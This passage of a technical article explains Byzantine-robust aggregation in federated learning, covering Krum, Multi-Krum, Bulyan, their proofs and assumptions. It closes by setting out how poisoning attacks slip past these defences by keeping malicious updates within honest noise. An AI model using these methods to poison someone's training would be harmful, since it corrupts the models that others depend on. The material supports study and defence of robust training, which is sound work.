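# Krum and the assumptions behind robust aggregation in federated learning

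## Federated learning and the threat of dishonest clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The participants, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own records to compute a change to the shared model, called an update, and sends only that update to a central server, which merges the updates into a new version of the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind models that learn from what people type and photograph on their phones. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank among the systems that now use federated learning.

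Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. Krum is a rule for merging updates when some may be malicious. Instead of averaging the updates, the server keeps the single one closest to its neighbours. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed Krum for distributed training in general, including jobs that a company splits across its own machines. They proved that it works under certain conditions. Later researchers applied Krum to federated learning, where the clients belong to other people, and carried over the same conditions.

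### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides each round of training into five steps. First, the server picks some of the eligible clients; a phone typically qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Second, it sends them the current model, represented as a vector w of d parameters. Third, each client computes an update from its own data. Fourth, the server applies an aggregation rule, a function that combines the n updates into one vector. Krum and its rivals change only this step. Fifth, the server moves the parameters by that vector, scaled by a step size, to get the model for the next round. A typical phone application needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds, spread over one to ten days.

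What a client computes in the third step depends on the training algorithm. In FedSGD each client computes one gradient, the direction in which its own loss rises fastest from the current parameters, and the server steps the opposite way:

w_new = w − η · Σ (s_k / S) · g_k

Here g_k is the gradient from client k, s_k the number of examples that client holds, S the total over all clients and η the step size. In FedAvg, each client takes many gradient steps locally and sends the difference between its final and initial parameters. A client with 600 examples that goes through them 20 times in batches of 50 takes 240 local steps before sending its update. If each client makes a single pass with all its examples in one batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD.

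McMahan and colleagues added the local steps because phones upload slowly, at perhaps a megabyte per second or less, and they found that FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds. But Avent and colleagues note that the more steps clients take on their own, the further their models drift apart before the server combines them. That drift matters for any rule that scores an update by its distance from the others. The original analysis of Krum does not cover drift because it assumes that honest clients send plain gradient estimates, as in FedSGD.

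### Ten banks or a billion phones

In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations. Avent and colleagues say there are usually 2 to 100 clients, while *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) allows for hundreds. The clients are almost always online, the server can address each one by name, and normally all of them take part in every round. An attacker who controls one client can therefore send an update every round and adjust it based on earlier rounds.

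Cross-device federated learning trains models on phones and other small devices. There may be as many as ten billion devices, and the server samples perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round. Each phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and 5% or more of the sampled devices drop out before they finish. The server keeps no identifier for individual phones, so it cannot track how each has behaved.

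The same percentage of attackers means very different numbers of clients in the two settings. One compromised bank in a consortium of ten is 10%. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, observed that leading attack papers assumed up to 25% of clients were compromised, and defence papers up to 50%; on Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would be 250 million phones. They also think model tampering is unlikely in cross-silo systems, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software. Their point about phones is hard to dispute, but contracts protect better against a client acting in bad faith than against a break-in.

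### What an attacker can do

A Byzantine client is one that may send any vector, through fault or malice. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors who "may do anything they wish".

Blanchard and colleagues adopt this worst case. Up to f of the n clients, which they call "workers", are Byzantine. These clients know the aggregation rule, see every honest update in a round before sending their own, and can coordinate. Only the server is assumed to be honest. The definition covers machines that stall as well as clients that attack deliberately, and a proof that holds against such an opponent also holds against any weaker opponent controlling the same number of clients.

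Most attacks in the literature are weaker in some respect. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training examples, for example by mislabeling them, and the client then runs the normal training code on them. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning because it also works by altering the update. Avent and colleagues leave open how much of the effect of model poisoning can be achieved with bad data. The difference in strength can be large. When Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked plain averaging on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%.

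Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies it as "availability" poisoning, since it makes the model useless to everyone. A backdoor causes a chosen error on chosen inputs without affecting the rest. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds, either whenever a picture carries a small mark that the attacker has added or whenever the car is green. According to NIST, routine monitoring of accuracy usually exposes an availability attack. It may well miss a backdoor, because overall accuracy barely changes. Krum's guarantee is about whether training still converges, so it addresses untargeted attacks but does not rule out backdoors, which a model can contain even if it converges.

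Finally, attackers differ in how much they know. An attacker with full knowledge sees the data and updates of every honest client, while one with partial knowledge sees only those of the clients they control. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, consider full knowledge rarely realistic because the data sit on many separate devices, and use it to estimate an upper bound on the damage. Partial knowledge is still quite useful. The server sends the current model to every selected client, including the attacker's, and the updates those clients would have sent honestly are a sample of what the others are probably sending. Separately, an attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule, and Fang and colleagues point out that a provider might publish it to win users' trust.

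### Why averaging fails

Against a Byzantine client with full knowledge, averaging gives no protection whatever. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues takes three lines:

1. Let the server output F = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ, where the weights λ are fixed and none is zero, and let client n be Byzantine.
2. For any target vector U, client n sends uₙ = (U − λ₁u₁ − … − λₙ₋₁uₙ₋₁) / λₙ.
3. Put this into the first line: the honest terms cancel, and F = U.

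Suppose a model has one parameter and five clients of equal weight, one of which is an attacker. The four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which add up to 4.2. The attacker wants the average to be −10, so the five values must sum to −50, and it sends −50 − 4.2 = −54.2. An attacker who could not see the honest values and guessed their sum at 4 would send −54 and get an average of −9.96, so full knowledge adds little beyond precision in this example.

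The argument works for any fixed weights, so weighting clients by the size of their datasets does not help. But it applies only to rounds in which the attacker takes part. In a cross-silo system, that is every round. If 0.01% of a phone population is compromised and the server samples 50 phones at a time, only about one round in 200 includes a compromised phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that deployed systems used only averaging, and they judged it highly robust at realistic shares of attackers. Yet in their own FEMNIST experiments, compromising one client in ten thousand lowered accuracy by ten points, which seems to conflict with that judgment.

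### Median and trimmed mean

The value −54.2 is clearly an outlier among the five numbers. The two main alternatives to Krum use the fact that such outliers are easy to spot, working on each parameter separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard analysis of both.

For each of the d parameters, the coordinate-wise median sorts the n values sent by clients and outputs the middle one, or the mean of the middle two when n is even. The five numbers in order are −54.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 1.0.

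The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also sorts the values, then drops a fraction β from each end and averages the rest. With β = 1/5, it drops −54.2 and 1.3, and the output is (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.1) / 3, or about 0.97. The average of the honest clients' values alone is 1.05.

The attacker makes both outputs a little low. Sending 0.8 instead of −54.2 would have produced exactly the same outputs. Under these rules, an extreme value does no more harm than a value at the edge of the honest range on the same side. Trimming also requires a guess at the number of attackers. Suppose two of the five clients send −54.2 and the honest values are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. Dropping one value from each end leaves one false value in, so the trimmed mean is about −17.4, while the median is still 1.0.

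Yin and colleagues also asked how much accuracy such protection must cost. Suppose each client holds s examples and the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Then no method can guarantee an error below the order of

(f/n) / √s + 1 / √(n·s)

The first term is the error that the Byzantine clients add, and it grows in proportion to their share. The second is the ordinary statistical error from having only n·s examples. The trimmed mean reaches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The median has an extra term of order 1/s, which does not affect the rate once each client holds at least about as many examples as there are clients. These rates omit constants and the dependence on d. Fang and colleagues stress that a rule with an optimal rate can still lose a great deal of accuracy in practice.

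An aggregation rule that works on one parameter at a time can output a vector that no client sent. For example, the coordinate-wise median of the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which leaves the model unchanged. Krum compares updates by their distance over all d parameters and always outputs one client's entire update.

### What "independent and identically distributed" means

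Krum's guarantee and the analysis of the median and trimmed mean both assume that honest clients are statistically alike. The technical term is "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. Identically distributed means that the same odds govern every draw. Independent means that one draw carries no information about another. Repeated throws of a single die are i.i.d., even if the die is loaded, because the odds stay the same from throw to throw. Throws of several dice, each loaded differently, are not identically distributed.

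Suppose all the clients' photographs were pooled, shuffled and dealt back out at random. Each honest client's gradient would then scatter around the same true gradient, and honest updates would differ only by chance. Blanchard and colleagues make this assumption, treating honest updates as i.i.d. vectors whose expected value is the true gradient.

Real clients, like the differently loaded dice, draw their data from different distributions. Kangaroos, in one example from Avent and colleagues, appear in photographs from Australia and from zoos, and parked cars are covered in snow only in some places. The data are not independent either, because phones tend to train at night while they charge, so at any given hour most updates come from one band of longitudes. Avent and colleagues conclude that the i.i.d. assumption almost never holds in practice, though it greatly simplifies the mathematics.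 It would also make attackers easier to detect, because if honest clients had similar data, an update far from all the others would be either bad luck or an attack. When their data differ, such an update may instead come from an honest client with unusual data, and the server cannot inspect the data to check.

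## The Krum rule and the conditions of its guarantee

If honest updates scatter around one true gradient, most of them lie fairly near each other, and the server can look for an update with many close neighbours. The way it measures closeness matters, because two cooperating attackers are enough to defeat the obvious measure.

### Closest to everyone

Blanchard and colleagues begin with a server that outputs the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. For any candidate u, that sum is

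Σᵢ ‖u − uᵢ‖² = n·‖u − ū‖² + a constant

where ū is the average of all n updates. So the rule picks whichever update lies nearest the average, and attackers can move the average.

Suppose a model has one parameter and five honest clients send 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, which average 1.22. If one attacker sends 100, the average of the six values rises to 17.68. The server picks the value closest to the average, which is the honest 1.6, because it is only 16 away while the attacker's value is 82 away. Now suppose a second attacker joins and sends 17.68. The average doesn't change, and the server outputs the second attacker's value because it equals the average. If the first attacker had sent 1,000 and the second 167.68, the output would have been 167.68. In general, when there are f attackers, f − 1 of them can move the average anywhere they like, and the last one can send that average.

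The opposite approach is to search every group of n − f updates for the most compact one. Attackers' updates that lie far from the rest cannot distort this search, but the number of groups grows very quickly, reaching about 5 × 10²⁰ with 100 clients and 20 attackers. Krum keeps the sum of distances, which takes little computation, but leaves out distant updates, as the group search does.

### Krum's score

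For each client i, the server computes the squared distance from uᵢ to every other update and adds up only the n − f − 2 smallest:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ closest to uᵢ

Krum then outputs the update with the lowest score. If two clients tie, it picks the update from the one with the lower client number. The rule is named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.

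Krum compares every pair of clients on every parameter, so its running time is of order n²d for n clients and d parameters, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues state in their *Brief Announcement*. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the server computes about five billion differences per round, whereas averaging needs a hundred million additions. The running time grows linearly with the size of the model but with the square of the number of clients, so aggregating updates from 5,000 phones takes 2,500 times as much computation as aggregating them from 100.

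With the same five honest values and two attackers, n = 7 and f = 2, so each score covers the three nearest neighbours.

| Update | Score if the attackers send 9 and 9 | Score if the attackers send 1.45 and 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.0825 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.135 |
| each attacker | 114.05 | 0.045 |

In the first case Krum returns 1.1. The two attackers are at distance zero from each other, but each score counts three neighbours, and the other two are honest values more than 7 away. In general, a Byzantine client can have at most f − 1 Byzantine neighbours, so at least n − 2f − 1 of the neighbours counted in its score are honest, and it can score well only by sending an update close to theirs.

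In the second case, the attackers submit values between 1.3 and 1.6. Krum returns one of them, 1.45, because it has the lowest score, 0.045. This does not violate the guarantee, which limits how far the output can be from the true gradient but does not require it to come from an honest worker.

### Multi-Krum

Krum discards every update but one, which wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. It is equivalent to Krum when m = 1 and to plain averaging when m = n. A common choice is m = n − f.

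In the example, that means m = 5. When the attackers send 9 and 9, Multi-Krum averages the five honest values and returns 1.22. When both send 1.45, Multi-Krum averages their values with 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 and returns 1.30. Krum returns 1.1 in the first case and 1.45 in the second, both further from the honest average than Multi-Krum's outputs.

The first Krum paper describes a procedure called m-Krum, which differs from Multi-Krum. In m-Krum, the server runs Krum, removes the selected update, rescores the remaining ones and repeats until it has selected m updates. This takes m times as much computation and requires n − m > 2f + 2. Blanchard and colleagues proved m-Krum resilient for large enough n. They mentioned the faster version, which scores every update once and later became known as Multi-Krum, only as an open problem.

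It is a little unclear who solved that problem. *Supplementary proofs*, the appendix to a 2019 system called AggregaThor, presents a proof that Multi-Krum is resilient in a weak sense, and gives its speed without attackers as √(m/n) times that of averaging. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, described their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. They use a newer criterion, the robustness coefficient, which compares a rule's worst-case squared error with the spread of the honest updates. Their description looks right for that criterion, but their broader statement that Multi-Krum had no theoretical guarantee at all is hard to reconcile with the 2019 appendix. Practitioners did not wait for either proof. Bareilles and colleagues list about a dozen papers that suggest a preference for Multi-Krum, some of which leave Krum out of their comparisons.

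### The criterion: (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

To prove anything about Krum, Blanchard and colleagues first needed a standard for an acceptable output. Let the honest updates be independent draws of a random vector G, whose expected value is the true gradient g. Let f Byzantine clients, in any positions, send any vectors, which may depend on the honest ones. For an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, an aggregation rule with output F is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient if

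1. ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0; and
2. for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖ʳ is at most a linear combination of products of moments of ‖G‖ whose orders add up to r.

Here E F is the output averaged over the random draws, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far one vector extends along another. With α = 30 degrees, the expected output must extend at least half as far in the direction of the gradient as the gradient itself. A small enough step against the output then lowers the loss on average. The first condition holds whenever E F lies within a distance ρ < ‖g‖ of g, with sin α = ρ/‖g‖. The second condition excludes rules that are right on average but occasionally return enormous vectors.

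This is a fairly weak standard. It constrains the expected output, not the output of any particular round. It also constrains the vector as a whole, so a single parameter can be badly wrong while the inner product stays positive. And it allows overshooting. If the true gradient in the example is 1.22, a rule that always returned 1.45 would meet the first condition even with α = 0, because 1.45 has the same sign and is larger.

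### The proposition

Write the noise in an honest update as E‖G − g‖² = dσ², so that σ² is the average variance per parameter and √d·σ is the typical length of the whole error vector. Blanchard and colleagues proved that if n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f)·√d·σ < ‖g‖

then Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, with sin α = η(n, f)·√d·σ / ‖g‖. The factor η depends only on the numbers of clients:

η(n, f) = √( 2·( n − f + [ f·(n − f − 2) + f²·(n − f − 1) ] / (n − 2f − 2) ) )

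The inequality is the noise condition, which requires the true gradient to be at least η times as long as the typical error in an honest worker's gradient estimate.

Krum's output has at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours, and the proof bounds the distance between the output and their average.

The case of an honest winner is easy. Two honest updates are independent draws around g, so their expected squared distance is 2dσ². Any of the n − f honest clients might win, and summing over them gives (n − f)·2dσ².

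If the winner is Byzantine, its vector can be anything, so statistics about honest clients do not apply to it directly. But because it won, its score is no higher than that of any honest client i. The score of i has two parts, one from its distances to honest neighbours and one from its distances to Byzantine neighbours. Statistics about honest clients can bound the first part but do not directly bound the second, because the attackers chose the Byzantine vectors.

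An honest client i has n − 1 other clients around it, of which n − f − 2 are its neighbours. At most f of the remaining f + 1 clients are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. This honest client is at least as far from i as every neighbour is, including any Byzantine ones. The proof can therefore replace each distance from i to a Byzantine neighbour with the distance from i to this honest client, so the bound on the winner's position depends only on distances between honest clients.

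The second case of the example illustrates the step. The neighbours of 1.3 are 1.2 and the two attackers at 1.45. The nearest of the remaining values, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6, is 1.1, at a distance of 0.2. Each attacker's squared distance from 1.3 is 0.0225, which is below 0.2² = 0.04. The score of 1.3 therefore cannot exceed 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09, and neither can the score of an attacker that scores lower than 1.3 does.

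The rest of the proof sums over all n − f − 1 candidates, because any of them could be the honest outsider, and multiplies by f, because any of the attackers could have sent the selected vector. These two steps produce the f² term in η. A similar argument bounds the length of a selected Byzantine vector by a multiple of the summed lengths of the honest ones, which gives the second condition.

One step of the proof assumes that the average of the winner's honest neighbours has expected value g. That would be true if the clients were picked in advance, but Krum picks neighbours because they are close together, so if the noise is skewed, they tend to come from its denser side. The conclusion still holds if this bias is bounded separately, which increases η by a factor of less than two.

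### The premises

The guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

- At most f of the n clients are Byzantine, the server knows f, and n > 2f + 2.
- Honest updates are independent, follow one distribution and have the true gradient as their expected value.
- The noise condition holds at the current parameters.
- The server is honest.
- Training runs in synchronous rounds, and the server sees each client's update separately.

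The operator can partly satisfy the first premise by recruiting enough clients. Krum needs five clients to tolerate one attacker, and with ten it can tolerate three. As n grows, the permitted share of attackers approaches one half. Blanchard and colleagues did not know whether this limit was the best possible, and it turned out to depend on the number of neighbours. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a variant, Krum\*, that counts n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2 and tolerates any f below n/2, so ten clients can include four attackers. With the extra neighbour, the clients outside the neighbour set may all be Byzantine, so the counting argument fails and the analysis needs a different proof. The change can also alter which client the rule selects. With four neighbours instead of three, the attackers at 1.45 score 0.1075 and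 the honest client at 1.3 scores 0.095, so the rule selects the honest client.

Besides requiring that attackers be few, Krum requires the server to know f, because the score depends on it. In a patent application filed in 2017, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, 2020) let the operator set the number of neighbours to n − f − k, adjusting k to how suspect the machines seem. In their example, some of the suspect machines lack a critical security update and others lack only a minor one. If only part of the group looks dangerous, the operator can lower k and count more neighbours. The application claims provable resilience for k = 2, and the other settings rely on the operator's judgment.

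The second premise is the i.i.d. assumption. A company that splits its own data among its own machines can satisfy it by shuffling the data, but a server coordinating phones or hospitals cannot.

The last two premises are that the server is reliable and that rounds are synchronous. Blanchard and colleagues suggest replicating the server across several machines, a standard technique in distributed computing, so that one failure cannot corrupt it. When a client sends nothing in a synchronous round, the server in their model fills in a vector of zeros. That vector is not an honest draw, so a silent client counts as Byzantine in the proof. If five of 100 phones drop out of a round, they take up five of the f places allowed for Byzantine clients. Blanchard and colleagues left open how to tolerate Byzantine clients without synchronous rounds.

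### How much noise the condition allows

The noise in a gradient shrinks as a client averages over more examples. A batch of b examples divides σ by √b, so a client can buy its way to the noise condition with larger batches. The required size is

b > η² · (noise of a single example / ‖g‖)²

where the noise of a single example is the typical length of the error in a gradient computed from that example alone. The table gives the smallest batch size that the condition allows in two cases: when this noise is as long as the gradient, and when it is ten times as long.

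| Clients n | Byzantine f | η | Batch size, noise equal to gradient | Batch size, noise ten times the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 6.3 | 41 | about 4,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 9.5 | 92 | about 9,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 36.1 | 1,304 | about 130,000 |
| 21 | 9 | 44.6 | 1,987 | about 199,000 |

These sizes bring α only slightly below 90 degrees, where the expected output may barely point in the right direction. To guarantee an α of 30 degrees, every client needs four times as many examples.

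Going from 4 attackers among 20 clients to 9 among 21, the largest number allowed, raises the required batch size more than twentyfold. Krum can therefore tolerate attackers making up nearly half the clients in principle, but at that level it needs gradients with very little noise. Blanchard and colleagues describe η as growing in proportion to n when f does. This holds for a fixed share of attackers below one half, but at the limit, where n = 2f + 3, the denominator in the formula is 1 and η grows like n to the power 1.5.

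Adding clients makes the condition harder to meet. At a constant 20% of attackers, going from 20 clients to 100 raises the required batch about fourteenfold, whereas averaging honest updates becomes more accurate as more clients join. Part of this increase comes from the proof method. Even with no attackers, η is √(2n), because the proof adds up the errors of every client that Krum might select, as though it could select them all at once. The true requirement is probably milder, and Blanchard and colleagues asked whether a smaller factor would do. But a server that relies on the proposition must still meet the condition as stated.

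The worked example does not meet this condition. The five honest values have a standard deviation of about 0.26, and η(7, 2) is about 7.3, so their product is about 1.9, while the gradient is only 1.2 if it is close to the honest average. Although the honest values look tightly bunched and all have the same sign, each client would need about two and a half times as many examples for the proposition to apply. Several later attacks exploit this noise in honest values.

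### What converges

A second proposition turns resilience in each round into a statement about training as a whole. Let Q be the loss, w the parameters and γₜ the step size in round t. Blanchard and colleagues assume that

- Q is never negative and is three times continuously differentiable;
- the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with γₜ = 1/t;
- the second, third and fourth moments of the honest gradients grow no faster than the matching powers of ‖w‖;
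- the noise condition holds at every w, with a single angle α; and
- far from the origin the gradient keeps a minimum length and points roughly along w, so that steps against it lead back inwards.

Then the gradient ∇Q converges to zero with probability one.

The last assumption keeps the parameters in a bounded region. Inside that region, the expected loss falls in every round up to an error of order γₜ², and these errors have a finite sum. The step sizes sum to infinity, so if the gradient stayed away from zero, the loss would fall without limit, which is impossible because the loss is never negative.

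The fourth assumption requires the noise to go to zero as training approaches a point where the gradient is zero. With a fixed batch size it generally does not, so the condition fails near the points where training is supposed to end. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge this and interpret their result more modestly, as showing that the parameters reach a region where ‖∇Q‖ is at most η·√d·σ, which they call "almost flat". Within that region, attackers can use the noise to bias the server's choice.

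How flat that is depends on η. If the typical honest error has length 0.1, the guarantee holds until the gradient's length falls to about 0.95 with 4 attackers among 20 clients, or about 4.5 with 9 attackers among 21. Clients could extend the guarantee to smaller gradients by using larger batches, but each halving of the gradient requires four times as many examples per batch.

Some common training practices also violate the other assumptions. Many networks use activation functions with a kink, so their loss is not differentiable everywhere, and a constant step size violates the second assumption. Such mismatches are common in the theory of neural-network training, and they matter less than the noise condition because they are unrelated to attackers.

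Even when every assumption holds, a vanishing gradient does not guarantee an accurate model, because the gradient is also zero at poor local minima and saddle points. Blanchard and colleagues note that for losses with many local minima, it is generally hopeless to prove more, even without attackers. But an attacker can push training consistently towards a bad stopping point, whereas noise from honest workers pushes it in random directions. The proposition also does not give the number of rounds training takes, which may matter as much as the final parameters for a server with a limited budget.

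### The 2017 experiments

The first paper contains no experiments. In the conference version, published later that year, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (*Machine Learning with Adversaries*, 2017) presented Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed training by stochastic gradient descent, and tested it on two small datasets. They used spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails labelled as spam or not, and MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, on which they trained a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network.

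The Krum experiments used two kinds of attacker. One sent random vectors with a very large spread, and the other sent the true gradient reversed and scaled up. With a third of the clients Byzantine, the model failed to learn under averaging but continued to learn under Krum.

Both attacks put the Byzantine updates far from the honest ones, like the pair of 9s in the worked example, which is the case Krum handles best. Neither tests Krum against attackers who stay close, like the pair at 1.45. The experiments also provide little evidence about the proposition, because honest clients computed their gradients on batches of only three examples. With 20 clients, 6 of them Byzantine, η is about 14.4, so batches of three would satisfy the noise condition only if the noise of a single example were less than an eighth of the gradient's length. That is unlikely, so Krum was probably working outside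 its guarantee, and it worked anyway because the attacks were crude.

Without attackers, Krum did clearly worse than averaging. The referees discuss this result at length in their reports, which NIPS published with *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). One wrote that Krum "lags far behind simple averaging" when nobody attacks. Krum does worse because it uses a single gradient, while an average of 20 honest gradients has about a twentieth of the variance of one. Krum picks a fairly central update, which helps a little, but it cannot recover the information in the other nineteen.

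Blanchard and colleagues offered two remedies. The first, larger batches, narrowed the gap. They measured the error after 500 rounds, which a second referee objected was early in training. Even with batches of 100, one client processes 50,000 examples in that time, less than one pass through MNIST. Krum uses exactly that many, since the server uses only one client's batch in each round. Averaging uses every client's batch, so comparing the two at a fixed round favours averaging. The results do not show how the two would compare near convergence.

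The second remedy was Multi-Krum with m = n − f, which improved on Krum in both speed and robustness, as Bareilles and colleagues read the published curves. The same referee pointed out that this choice of m assumes the server knows the number of attackers, and asked for results with other values. Since m is supposed to trade speed against safety, results for a single value cannot show how the two change with m.

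The third referee voted against the paper, arguing that, given these results, nobody would accept the loss of accuracy unless they were sure that a third of their machines would misbehave, and that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates. The objection is reasonable for accidental failures, since a few broken machines in a large fleet often do limited harm. It is weaker for attacks, because a single Byzantine client with full knowledge can set the average to any value. The experiments could not resolve this because they included no case with only one or two well-informed attackers.

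The patent application describes a compromise in which the server averages with probability p in each round and otherwise runs Krum, with p falling as training goes on. This recovers some of the lost speed when all clients are honest. But one Byzantine client can dictate the update in any round that uses the average, and those rounds are most frequent at the start of training.

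## Harmful updates that stay within honest noise

In the worked example, the two attackers both submitted 1.45, which was among the honest values, and Krum selected one of their updates. That did little harm, because with one parameter any value near the honest ones is nearly right. With a million parameters, an update can be as close to the honest updates as those are to each other and still ruin the model.

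### The room that high dimension leaves

Suppose each parameter of an honest update varies independently around the true gradient with standard deviation σ. The difference between two honest updates then has variance 2σ² in each parameter. Over d parameters the squared distance adds up to about 2dσ², so two honest updates lie about √(2d)·σ apart. For a million parameters that distance is about 1,414σ, and it varies by only about σ from pair to pair.

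An attacker who knows the honest mean can send an update that is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. The mean has no noise, so it lies only √d·σ from each honest update, a squared distance of dσ². The attacker can send the mean in every parameter except one and shift that one by √d·σ. The squared distance to each honest update is then dσ² + dσ² = 2dσ², the same as between two honest clients. For a million parameters the shift is 1,000σ, yet the update does not stand out under a rule that compares only distances. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) made this argument in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* and built an attack on it.

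Several attackers can go further by sending identical copies. Let L be the length of their common shift away from the honest mean. Each attacker has f − 1 copies at distance zero, so only n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours add to its score, which comes to (n − 2f − 1)·(dσ² + L²). Once L exceeds √d·σ, an honest client's nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is (n − f − 2)·2dσ². The attackers have the lower score as long as

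L < √( (n − 3) / (n − 2f − 1) ) · √d·σ

A single attacker can shift its update exactly √d·σ from the honest mean. Twelve attackers among 51 clients can shift theirs 1.36 times as far, and 11 among 25 can go 3.3 times as far. At Krum's limit, where n = 2f + 3, the factor is √f, which agrees with the extra leeway that El Mhamdi and colleagues found when attackers submit identical copies. The calculation is idealised because it assumes that the noise is independent across parameters and that the attackers know the honest mean exactly. It limits only the total length of the shift, so the attackers can divide that length among the parameters as they like.

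Newer proofs also leave room for harmful updates. For 51 clients and 12 attackers, the 2026 bounds by Bareilles and colleagues put the worst-case error of Krum (in the version that counts one more neighbour) between about 1.3 and 2.9 times √d·σ. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f, the range is about 1.3 to 2.3 times √d·σ.

The one-parameter attack does not have to violate any assumption behind Krum's guarantee. If the noise condition holds, √d·σ is small compared with the true gradient, so a shift of that size in one parameter leaves the output pointing roughly the right way. Krum is guaranteed only to shrink the gradient, and attackers who push one parameter the same way in every round can steer training to a flat region where the model is useless. El Mhamdi and colleagues said that their attack did not contradict the proof of convergence. In a later attack paper, Baruch and colleagues described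 it as negating the proof that Krum is Byzantine-resilient, which overstates the result.

### Bulyan

A shift of 1,000σ is invisible in the distance between two long vectors but glaring in a list of values for the one parameter concerned. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore combined Krum with a step that works on each parameter separately. They called the combination Bulyan:

1. The server runs Krum on all n updates and moves the selected one to a shortlist.
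2. It runs Krum again on the updates that remain, and repeats until the shortlist holds n − 2f updates.
3. For each parameter, it finds the median of the shortlisted values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

With 51 clients and 12 attackers, the shortlist holds 27 updates. Even if all 12 attackers' updates are on it, the other 15 are honest, which is a majority, so the median of each parameter lies within the honest range. A value 1,000σ away is never among the three that the server averages. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Bulyan keeps the error in any one parameter to the order of σ, however many parameters the model has.

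Descriptions of Bulyan give slightly different counts. In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the shortlist holds n − 2f − 2 updates and the server averages n − 4f − 2 values. With this shorter list, Krum still has 2f + 3 updates to choose from in its last run, the minimum its guarantee requires.

Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so it tolerates just under a quarter of clients being Byzantine, while Krum tolerates just under half. A consortium of ten banks can include three attackers under Krum but only one under Bulyan. Running Krum repeatedly takes less computation than it seems to, because the server can compute the distances between updates once and reuse them. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) lists the same order of running time, n²d, for both rules. Bulyan also uses very little of what honest clients send when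 the number of attackers is near the limit. In the example, it averages three values out of 51 for each parameter.

Bulyan does not relax the noise condition either. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* gives it the same factor η as Krum, about 23.5 for 51 clients and 12 attackers. Also, an error of order σ in each of d parameters adds up to an error of order √d·σ in the whole update, the rate Chang and colleagues list for Bulyan. Shifting each of a million parameters by one σ moves the update as far as shifting a single parameter by 1,000σ, but none of the small shifts stands out in its own parameter.

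### A little in every parameter

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, built an attack from such small shifts. All the attackers send the same update, in which every parameter j equals μⱼ + z·σⱼ, the honest mean plus z honest standard deviations. They can estimate μⱼ and σⱼ without seeing the honest updates. Under the i.i.d. assumption, their own clients hold data from the same distribution as everyone else's, so they can use what those clients would have sent honestly. The server relies on the same assumption to spot outliers.

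Baruch and colleagues derived z from the median. For the attackers' value to be the median, the attackers and the honest clients whose values lie further out must together form a majority.

1. A majority is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ clients, so the attackers need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest clients beyond them.
2. They take the largest z for which Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations.

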